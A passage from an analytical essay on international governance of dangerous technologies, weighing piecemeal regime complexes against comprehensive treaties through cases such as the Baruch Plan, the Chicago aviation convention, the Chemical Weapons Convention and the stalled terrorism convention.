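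Keohane and Victor object to judging real regime complexes against imaginary comprehensive regimes, but they come close to the reverse mistake. They compare the known failures of the Kyoto system with a regime complex that would meet their criteria, and no such complex existed yet. They argue persuasively that a monopoly can block improvement, but have less evidence that a loose arrangement would have cut emissions more. In the version published in 2011, they saw "little reason for optimism" that the emerging complex would reduce emissions quickly enough to meet widely discussed goals.

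Keohane's slides for a 2010 lecture at the London School of Economics stated that an optimal comprehensive arrangement would be better than a regime complex, but presented regime complexes as the best option under the political conditions of the time. The argument gives little guidance on how long to wait for powerful states' interests to converge, a question that matters more when the hazard could cause irreversible damage in the meantime.

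### The older case for small steps

The idea that governments do better with small steps is older than the study of regime complexes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended "piecemeal social engineering" against attempts to rebuild society from a single blueprint. He wanted reformers to tackle the most urgent evils and improve one institution at a time. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom 1959) gave a similar account of how officials make policy. Both works were mainly about reform within a country, so their premises need checking before anyone applies them to treaties.

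The argument starts from the limits of what people can know. Lindblom imagined an official responsible for inflation who ranks every relevant value, lists every possible policy, including the abolition of markets, and works out which one serves those values best. No one could gather that much information. A more realistic official aims to keep prices level, considers a few other goals such as employment, and ignores the rest. Treaty negotiators have at least as much to find out, since they must also predict what other governments will do. *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing* concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well, and that evidence for its assumptions about people's mental limits and conflicting preferences has grown stronger. It also finds that his positive case for small steps has a more mixed record.

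Small steps are also supposed to make agreement easier. Popper thought people could agree more readily on existing evils than on an ideal society, and Lindblom observed that people with different values could often support the same policy. Likewise, among the ten states, a government that wants safer devices and one that wants to sell more of them might both support accident reporting. But agreeing on one step does not give them a reason to agree on the next, and the easy steps may use up concessions that negotiators could have traded for agreement on harder steps.

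Another premise is that people can learn from a small change because they can trace its effects. If a government changes everything at once, it can't easily tell which change caused which result. The same problem can arise when separate international bodies act at the same time. If accidents fall after the export pact and the testing pact both tighten their rules, neither secretariat knows which change helped.

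Finally, gradual reform should make small mistakes easy to reverse and soon give policymakers another chance. Popper expected a failed reform of one institution to do limited damage, and Lindblom expected officials to return to the same problem repeatedly. If a different forum handles the next crisis, the people who made the first mistake may never revisit it. Lock-in can then turn a small early choice into a serious problem. Neither Popper nor Lindblom recommended waiting for a disaster before taking the first step, so their arguments support gradual reform better than they support reform prompted by crises.

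### Errors that people can survive

The obvious objection to trial and error with dangerous technologies is that one error may be too many. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examined this objection in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere. They argue that trial and error works well when the effects of mistakes are bearable and clear information about them arrives fairly soon. Risky technologies often meet neither condition. An error may affect the whole planet or do irreversible damage, and persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Regulators also could not watch all chemicals equally closely, because more than 60,000 were in commercial use.

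Morone and Woodhouse propose changing the conditions of trial and error so that people can make mistakes safely and learn from them. They reject the usual alternative, thorough analysis in advance, because it needs the information that is missing. Under their approach, regulators should begin by protecting against the worst outcomes and err on the side of caution. Regulators should also test hazards under controlled conditions, study actual mishaps, and concentrate on the most important uncertainties. As they learn more, they can tighten or relax the original precautions.

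Genetic engineering came closest to this pattern. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes from other organisms might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. Regulators prohibited the most dangerous experiments and required containment for others according to their risk. Researchers then tested some worst-case scenarios in secure laboratories. When the tests and ordinary experience were reassuring, regulators gradually relaxed the rules. The early rules could be wrong in detail because the precautions limited the harm from mistakes.

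Other problems need different adjustments. If results take too long to arrive, people can try several approaches at once, as Manhattan Project scientists did when they did not know which method of enriching uranium would work. If causes are hard to separate, governments can run pilot programmes. For emergencies that leave no time to learn, people can practise with simulations, as pilots do. But some hazards are hard to test in these ways. A deliberate reactor meltdown would be dangerous and would show only one of many ways an accident could unfold, and no laboratory can reproduce a change in the whole atmosphere.

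Morone and Woodhouse were encouraged by the absence of a civilian technological catastrophe in the United States, but allowed that the country might have been lucky or that some harms had not yet appeared. They excluded military technology, where they thought the potential for catastrophe was almost certainly greater. Their cases also took place mainly within one country, whose government could restrict nearly everyone doing the dangerous work, whereas no one can impose such restrictions on all states. If nine of ten states contain their experiments and the tenth does not, its mistake may still harm the other nine. The initial precautions therefore need to cover every state capable of causing the catastrophe, even if states settle other matters piece by piece.

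Separate authorities can make learning easier, though. In the 1920s, American growers largely ignored their own government's advice about arsenic on fruit. In late 1925, after a British family fell ill from imported American apples, British inspectors found contaminated fruit across the country and the British government threatened an embargo. American shippers then limited arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold in the United States improved too, but its residues stayed higher than Britain allowed because farmers had strong support in Congress. British regulators had exposed their American counterparts' mistake and forced a partial correction because they controlled access to the British market.

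### When each kind of fragmentation does harm

A missing link between two bodies does harm when one has information that would change what the other does, and nobody passes it on in time. The faulty valve that state 8 reports matters to the testing laboratory only if other models use a similar valve. An official who attends both bodies' meetings may be a sufficient link if the fault develops slowly, but if it could cause a disaster next week, the bodies need a procedure that doesn't depend on who attends. A missing link does little or no harm when the two bodies deal with unrelated hazards.

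The harm from gaps in coverage depends on whether the states outside the arrangement can supply the technology, cause the damage themselves, or attract firms that want to avoid the rules. Membership matters less when the states inside can control access to something outsiders need. Keohane and Victor give the example of the 1970s rules against oil pollution from ships. Compliance rose sharply once ports could turn away ships that broke the rules, because shipowners needed access to the major ports. Controlling access does not work against a state that can build a dangerous device at home and does not need the members' markets.

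Two rules can differ without conflicting. If one pact allows 50 units of a toxin and another allows 30, a state in both can keep to 30 and obey both. The difference does harm if firms can choose to operate under the weaker pact. A contradiction, such as the one facing states 3 and 4, forces governments to break a rule, leave a pact or renegotiate. It does the most damage where people must make long-term investments without knowing which rule will last, or where following one rule worsens the hazard the other is meant to reduce. A contradiction can also push states to negotiate a better rule, but the harm continues while they talk. During the negotiations over HFCs, industry kept using the gases and they kept building up in the atmosphere.

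## What happened when states tried a comprehensive design?

States have tried several times to bring a whole dangerous technology, or a whole type of threat, under a single treaty. They succeeded with civil aviation in 1944 and with chemical weapons in 1993. They failed with atomic energy in 1946 and have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000.

| Attempt | Time to agreement | States covered | Strength of the rules | What existed in the meantime |
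| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | Never agreed | None | Would have been very strong: international ownership of dangerous plants, penalties without a veto | Almost nothing until 1957 |
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation, 1944 | Five weeks of talks; in force after 28 months | 193 | Detailed standards, but a state may depart from one if it gives notice | Older regional and European-led treaties, then a provisional organisation from 1945 |
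| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 24 years of talks (1968 to 1992); in force in 1997 | 193 | A complete ban with inspections | A 1925 ban on use; export controls by a club from 1985 |
| Comprehensive convention on terrorism | 26 years so far | None | Draft would oblige states to prosecute or extradite | Separate treaties on particular crimes |

### Atomic energy in 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed putting all atomic energy under an International Atomic Development Authority. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under its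 licence. This division would have made inspection simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended.

Baruch took most of this from a report prepared for the State Department. His main change, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was to add enforcement. The State Department report had deliberately avoided the subject to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted violations to carry fixed penalties that none of the five great powers could block with its Security Council veto. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working.

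Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Members would have had to destroy all their stocks within three months of signing, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), while a committee studied policing and sanctions. The two governments wanted some of the same steps but in opposite orders. The Americans would not give up the bomb before controls existed, and the Soviets would not accept controls while the Americans kept it. They also disagreed about the veto, which mattered greatly to the Soviets because most UN members opposed them. Gromyko rejected the American plan both as a whole and in its separate parts, so breaking it into pieces would not have helped.

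The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. This was probably more a matter of presentation than a concession. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose all verification, and Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Four decades later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

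The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence against comprehensive design, because Gromyko's much narrower treaty failed too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Their explanations for Baruch's failure include the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy, and a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. Most of these would have obstructed any agreement that restrained the Soviet bomb programme. The two governments may have been unable to agree on any arrangement in 1946.

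### The nuclear agreements that came later

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It had little of the power Baruch had wanted. The agency inspects plants but does not own them, and it reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the agency's board of 35 states, 13 of which hold seats because of their nuclear capability.

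The 1963 test ban began as an attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but they could not agree on inspections inside their territory to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' territory. Radioactive fallout declined, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. Fallout was the harm that most alarmed the public, so reducing it probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban.

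The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promised never to acquire the weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. The treaty thus gave a central role to an agency that states had created eleven years earlier, mainly for another purpose. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their export rules, beginning with a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their allies to forgo nuclear weapons, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes.

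By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had joined the United States in testing bombs. Almost every other country eventually joined the treaty, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts four that developed weapons after staying out or, in one case, leaving. The piecemeal approach had produced good individual components and nearly full membership, but the missing countries were among those that mattered most. The resulting arrangement was far weaker than the one Baruch proposed, but his plan achieved far less.

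The main nuclear agreements covering other countries came before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the superpowers, though the history is sometimes told as if the superpowers made deals first and other countries joined later. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, date the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1968 and the first SALT agreements to 1972. The IAEA is older still, and the test ban had three original parties and was open to all states. The superpowers did set up an emergency hotline in June 1963, but it placed no limits on weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, credits SALT with preparing the way for more comprehensive arms reductions, which is plausible only for later cuts in the superpowers' own arsenals. For AI, Kissinger and Allison recommend starting with early talks between the United States and China, with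 a wider order to follow.

A weaker version of the claim is more convincing: the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding about other countries' weapons before they formally limited their own missiles. They settled the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, then presented identical drafts in 1967. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

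### One treaty for civil aviation

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago for five weeks in November and December 1944. Governments expected airlines to cross borders in large numbers once the war ended, and pilots would need compatible charts, radio procedures and rules of the air. The meeting was not a response to an air disaster. The Soviet Union did not attend, and joined the resulting convention only in 1970.

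The Chicago Convention sets out general duties and creates the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The technical detail is in annexes, now 19 of them, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO's council of 36 member states can adopt or change an annex by a two-thirds vote. The new or amended annex takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object. No parliament has to ratify it, so the rules can keep up with new aircraft and avoid much of the lock-in that affects ordinary treaties.

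The drawback is that a state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. ICAO also did not begin compulsory safety audits until 1999. Airlines still have a strong reason to comply. A country must recognise another's certificates for aircraft and crews if they meet the minimum standards, but it can refuse those that don't, so an airline that ignores the rules may be unable to land abroad.

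The convention also replaced two earlier aviation treaties, of 1919 and 1928. Its members had to withdraw from both, which removed a likely source of conflict. Negotiators on plant genes, by contrast, had to work around earlier rules that still had defenders. Replacement was easier in aviation because the new treaty kept the 1919 treaty's central principle, that each state has sovereignty over its airspace.

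The convention left out some of the hardest subjects. It largely excludes military aircraft, and it settled little about who could fly which commercial routes. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain, whose airlines were weaker, wanted an international authority to share out the traffic. Delegates wrote two optional side agreements on traffic rights, but states negotiated most routes in pairs, beginning with an American–British agreement in 1946. The conference therefore produced a comprehensive arrangement for safety but a fragmented one for commerce.

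The convention also did not deal with hijacking. States added treaties on crimes against aircraft one by one. Under a treaty signed in Tokyo in 1963, members had to help return a hijacked aircraft to its commander, but they did not have to punish the hijacker. Hijackings then became frequent, and many of the hijackers wanted to reach Cuba. In September 1970 Palestinian militants blew up three empty airliners on a Jordanian airstrip. Three months later, states concluded the Hague Convention, which requires a country that finds a hijacker on its territory to extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution. A treaty against sabotage followed in 1971.

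Each treaty needed its own ratifications, which created a risk of fragmentation that ICAO helped to limit. Its legal committee had started work on the Hague treaty before the attacks in Jordan, so a draft was ready when governments wanted one. In 1974 the council adopted an annex on security, which also reached ICAO members that had not ratified the hijacking treaties. The treaties still had inconsistent definitions. For some purposes, a flight began under the Tokyo treaty when the aircraft applied power to take off, but under the Hague treaty when its doors closed. States did not agree on a protocol to align the definitions until 2014.

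ICAO's members could not agree on sanctions against countries that sheltered hijackers, and proposals for a sanctions treaty failed in 1973. The United States and Cuba made their own agreement on hijackers that year, and in 1978 the leaders of seven rich countries declared that they would stop flights to and from countries that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. ICAO, a standing body with nearly universal membership, had been good at writing common rules, but two states, and later a group of seven, threatened or imposed consequences.

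### Chemical weapons, from a ban on use to a complete ban

After the gas attacks of the First World War, states agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. Many also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the ban closer to a promise not to use gas first. The protocol did not provide for inspections, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

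Talks on a fuller ban began in Geneva in 1968. States soon began to handle biological weapons separately and banned them in 1972, but a ban on chemical weapons took another two decades. A ban on possession is much harder to check than a ban on use, because many chemicals have both peaceful and harmful uses. Inspectors would have to enter commercial factories as well as military bases, and governments feared this would expose industrial and military secrets. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984, but the Soviet Union did not accept the principle of mandatory inspections on demand until 1987. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made the existing ban look inadequate. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, and negotiators finished the text the next year.

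The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, along with the ingredients used to make it, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if governments don't yet know it exists.

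A definition by purpose is flexible, but it gives inspectors little idea of where to look, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, to guide them.

| List | Type of chemical | Example | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | At most one tonne per country, for a few purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Some peaceful uses, but a significant risk | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations, inspections, and no trade with non-members |
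| Schedule 3 | Produced in large quantities for industry | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declarations, and inspections of larger plants |
| Not listed | Everything else | Chlorine, used to treat water | Banned as a weapon, but without routine controls on most of it |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely inspects declared sites. A member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield unrelated secrets. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. This is close to what Baruch wanted in 1946, since no single state can block the procedure. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, no government requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments feared the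 consequences of a wrong accusation.

By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But the convention did not prevent every use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the organisation's investigators later attributed several further attacks to Syrian forces, some with chlorine. Egypt and North Korea never joined the convention, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

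Like the Chicago Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes. The attempted murder of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 exposed a weakness in the convention's lists of chemicals. Members corrected it without a new treaty by adding the family of nerve agents involved to Schedule 1. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so the agents were already illegal as weapons, and the change mainly extended the duties to declare them and open sites to inspection.

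A favourable balance of interests made all this easier. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) argues that states could ban chemical and biological weapons more readily because some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they had. On this view, the superpowers accepted a strict regime for chemical weapons partly because they could do without them, and would not have accepted one for nuclear weapons.

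### The unfinished convention on terrorism

The hijacking treaties became a model for treaties on other crimes. In 1980 states adopted one on protecting nuclear material, in 1988 one on attacks against ships, and in 1991 one on marking plastic explosives so that security staff can detect them. States did not have to settle who counts as a terrorist to adopt any of these. Most treaties of this kind describe a physical act, such as seizing a ship, and require members to make it a crime and to extradite or prosecute suspects.

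India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, as its ambassador recalled in the Greek Herald's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*. The General Assembly set up a committee that year to work on terrorism treaties. According to an unofficial 2016 transcript from Human Rights Voices, a UN official told delegates that their work had produced three treaties, all in force, while negotiations on the comprehensive convention had continued since 2000. The three cover bombings (1997), the financing of terrorism (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005).

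The comprehensive draft needs a general definition of terrorism, and governments disagree about whom it should exempt. Pieris (2024), who chaired the 2024 talks, reported demands in *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* that the convention distinguish terrorism from a people's right to self-determination and that it not affect military forces. The draft under discussion still dated from 2013. It contained Articles 1, 2 and 4 to 27, but not Article 3, which was to settle what conduct the convention excludes.

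These disputes also affected the narrower treaties, but states found ways around them. The bombing treaty exempts the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, though some states have refused similar wording in the comprehensive draft. The nuclear terrorism treaty stalled for several years over states' use of nuclear weapons, until negotiators added a clause saying that the treaty did not address whether such use was legal. Governments could tolerate an exemption for one type of attack, but it became much more contentious when it would apply to all political violence.

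The separate treaties are partly linked. The 1999 treaty makes it a crime to finance any of the offences in the nine earlier treaties listed in its annex. But a state that has not joined one of the nine may exclude it, so gaps in an older treaty's membership can carry over into the newer one. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council used its binding powers to require every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It did this without defining terrorism, which extended coverage quickly but left each government free to use its own definition.

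Acts that none of the treaties covers remain a problem. In October 2026 India again urged early adoption of the comprehensive convention and asked for accountability for the attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, where gunmen shot dead 26 people in April 2025 (New Indian Express, *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack*, 2026). The bombing treaty covers explosives and devices that release poison or radiation, but not ordinary gunfire. The practical harm from this gap is hard to estimate, since murder is already a crime everywhere and many countries have other extradition agreements. A comprehensive convention would add a general duty to extradite or prosecute, although a government that sponsors an armed group might not join or comply.

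The negotiations continue but have made little progress. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* for the 2025 session records two meetings of the working group, after which states deferred the matter for another year. In July 2026 the General Assembly again called for a comprehensive convention, in a resolution on its wider counter-terrorism strategy. The resolution passed by 140 votes to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against, ending a run of decisions by consensus. The objections concerned the strategy more than the convention. In the debate, described in *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, Mexico's delegate blamed the lack of a general treaty for "legal vagueness and fragmentation". The Assembly's legal committee took up the subject again from 5 to 7 October 2026, with a recommendation to set up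 another working group. The United Nations had published no result by early November.

### What the two successes share

In both successes, the powerful states that joined expected to gain from common rules, or at least to lose little. Airlines could not operate worldwide without shared procedures, and the superpowers could defend themselves without gas. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union would have had to give up a bomb programme that Stalin considered vital.

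The successful negotiators also left out disputes that could have prevented agreement. The Chicago negotiators left commercial air routes largely to later bargaining, and the chemical weapons negotiators dealt with biological weapons separately. "Comprehensive" treaties may therefore succeed partly because they omit some issues that their names imply they cover. The terrorism negotiators have less room to do this because their unresolved dispute is over the subject of the treaty itself.

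Rules that are easy to revise probably help an arrangement last, but they do not explain why states agreed to it, since Baruch's plan also provided for regular review of the line between dangerous and safe activities. Earlier agreements do not fully explain it either, since terrorism has older treaties to build on, just as aviation and chemical weapons did.

Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a general rule. With two successes and two failures, it is easy to find a trait that seems to explain the difference. Suppose someone considers ten unrelated traits, each with a 50% chance of being present in any one case. The chance that a particular trait perfectly separates the successes from the failures, in either direction, is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. *AI and Arms Control* draws on a wider range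 of successes and failures, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. A larger set still has the problem of comparing unlike technologies, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* advises against expecting too much from simple historical analogies.

Comparisons within a case are more informative, because the states and their interests stay roughly the same. The three nuclear powers failed to ban all tests and then quickly banned some. The UN committee on terrorism finished three narrow treaties while the comprehensive one stalled. These are good reasons to think that smaller agreements are easier to reach when governments are divided, but much weaker evidence that a series of them will eventually cover the hardest part. States did adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and 25 years later several,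 including the United States and China, had not done so.

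## Which features of a technology favour one approach over the other?

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests partly because distant instruments could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes. Physical facts like this affect which agreements states can reach and how much a partial agreement achieves. Governments also face different obstacles when a technology is new than when industries depend on it.

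### Weak rules early, fixed rules late

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) tries to explain why states usually adopt declarations, guidelines and other texts with little legal force while a technology is new, and why the binding treaties they write once it has matured mostly repeat existing rules. David Collingridge described a similar "dilemma of control" in 1980. When a technology is easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control is slow and expensive.

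Rabitz's explanation for the weak early rules begins with countries' unequal capacities. At first, a few countries have most of the laboratories, patents and expertise. They gain most from the technology and want few limits on it, while other countries mainly bear the risks if these cross borders. For example, governments with strong biotechnology industries favour rules that do not hinder exports of genetically modified food, while governments with weak industries favour precaution.

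Uncertainty also makes agreement harder. Governments may not know what the technology does, whether engineers can make it work, or whether it will be profitable, so they reach different estimates of what they would gain from a deal. Both obstacles tend to shrink as the technology spreads and people gain experience with it, which makes stronger rules possible.

By then, however, lock-in has set in, and it extends to the weak early rules. Later negotiators build on these rules instead of starting again, so the rules become more binding but their content hardly changes. Rabitz's example is nuclear power, where later safety treaties mostly gave legal force to existing guidance.

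The theory fits the failure of 1946 fairly well, since only one country had the bomb and nobody knew how the technology would develop. It fits chemical weapons less well. States banned their use in 1925, and the 1993 treaty went much further by banning possession and requiring inspections and the destruction of stockpiles. Lock-in may be weaker for a weapon that armies can do without than for a technology that supplies a country's electricity.

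Rabitz's claim that states would have written better nuclear safety rules without lock-in is also hard to check. Even without lock-in, governments might have rejected stronger oversight because they disliked foreign inspectors. Rabitz cites several scholars who found the same weaknesses in monitoring and review, so the evidence that the rules fall short is better than the evidence that lock-in is the reason.

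### Synthetic biology at the early stage

Synthetic biology is the design or re-engineering of living things, for instance by assembling cells from standard parts or altering the genes of a whole wild species. Rabitz uses it as the example of a technology too new for lock-in. Companies are only starting to sell products and no single industry lobbies for the field, so in principle states are still fairly free to choose how to govern it.

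Existing international institutions have done little to govern synthetic biology. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, which cover some uses of synthetic biology against disease. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed possible misuse without agreeing on specific rules. States have adopted non-binding decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity and its protocol on modified organisms, but these mostly repeat existing duties. As of early 2025, Rabitz found no international standards for assessing the risks of synthetic biology and almost no dedicated means of sharing the technology with poorer countries.

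Both of Rabitz's early obstacles are present in synthetic biology. Governments struggle to define the field and distinguish it from older genetic engineering, and the effects of many planned uses are very hard to predict. Research is concentrated in China and a handful of industrialised countries. Countries with little research want access to the technology, a share of the profits or protection from the risks. The United States has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' patents or impose heavy risk assessments.

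The work has also split by hazard among health, weapons and environmental bodies, because existing forums each took the part that resembled their earlier work, much as they had with plant genes. This happened without a disaster, so a government that waits for an incident before planning may find that several partial arrangements are already in place.

### When to act

In Rabitz's theory, acting early and waiting both look unattractive, so the choice depends on how quickly agreement becomes easier and how quickly existing practices become locked in. Suppose a technology does the same amount of harm every year for 30 years. At the start, states can agree only on rules that would prevent 20% of the harm, but everyone can still change how they use the technology. After ten years, states could agree on rules that would prevent 50% if everyone could still change, but only 70% of practice is still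 open to change, so the rules would prevent 35%. After 20 years, the figures are 80% and 30%, so the rules would prevent 24%.

| Course of action | Calculation | Years' worth of harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak rules at the start, never strengthened | 30 × 20% | 6 |
| Wait ten years | 20 × 35% | 7 |
| Wait 20 years | 10 × 24% | 2.4 |
| Weak rules at the start, stronger ones after ten years | 10 × 20% + 20 × 30% | 8 |

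The last row covers the case in which the early rules add to lock-in, leaving only 60% of practice open to change after ten years instead of 70%. Starting small still does better than waiting ten years, and would do worse only if the early rules pushed that share below 50%. A small early step is therefore a good choice if states make it easy to replace, for instance with an expiry date or a fixed date for renegotiation, but a poor one if it fixes definitions that industry then builds around.

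A treaty strong enough to prevent 80% of the harm from the start would do far better than any of these, preventing 24 years' worth of harm. On Rabitz's theory, states usually cannot get such a treaty. The main exception Rabitz allows is when states trade concessions on unrelated subjects, which is easier in a broad negotiation. Under uncertainty, a detailed early treaty might also regulate the wrong thing. An early framework convention with easily revised protocols would avoid some of that risk, but its duties would be weak at first.

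The calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly over time. If most of the danger lies in one catastrophe that could happen in the first few years, rules that take effect in year ten may come too late to help, however strong they are.

### An input that few can make

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on making this material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The plants that make it are usually large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a small, quick job that can pass for ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors might have to search many military bases to find it. States therefore gain much more from controlling the material than from trying to detect its conversion into weapons.

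A scarce input favours a club, because a few suppliers can restrict it without everyone else's agreement. The nuclear suppliers' export rules of the 1970s worked this way. Concentrated capacity was an advantage there, although Rabitz treats it as an obstacle to cooperation. It makes rules imposed by a few states easier to enforce, even though it makes a treaty that all states accept harder to negotiate. Rabitz acknowledges that small groups with most of the resources can create rules that benefit everyone, but expects this to happen mainly in areas other than technology.

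The advantage lasts only while there are few suppliers and all of them cooperate. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, outside the suppliers' rules. States may therefore need to bring likely new suppliers into the arrangement while there are still few suppliers.

### Telling peaceful uses from military ones

Almost every weapon has a related peaceful technology, so calling a technology dual use does little to show whether states can control it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces the label with two measures: how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one, and integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It assesses 24 technologies, some of them twice because they had changed, for a total of 29 cases.

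| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships. Agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow scope | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

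Military and civilian uses of a technology are easier to separate when the two versions look different and are made differently, as warships and merchant ships are. It also helps if armies keep the military version in different places, or if converting the civilian version takes a long time. Nuclear technology is hard to separate in all these respects, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb.

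Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s armies were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

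Space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft as the technology developed. When states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, American officials thought they could recognise a nuclear weapon in orbit without inspections. Spacecraft later became able to approach and dock with one another, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian.

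These histories are better evidence than the totals in the table, because the same two governments got different results as the technology changed. The rocket case is harder to interpret because spy satellites also improved. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement of the 1970s mainly to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe point to an American intelligence estimate that stressed physical differences between the rockets. The satellites and the physical differences probably both helped.

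When a technology's peaceful and military uses are hard to separate, a comprehensive treaty needs more inspection, and states have a reason to prefer a piecemeal agreement that regulates only the part everyone can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered the use of gas on the battlefield, which soldiers would notice, and did not restrict factories. Where both measures are unfavourable, Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of whether they have it. However, a violation then becomes visible only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an attack on one satellite, but much less so for the release of a contagious disease.

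### What else inspectors would learn

Inspections can solve the problem of look-alike uses only if governments admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country can always prove its compliance by letting others look, so fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. But inspectors who can confirm the absence of banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country more effectively.

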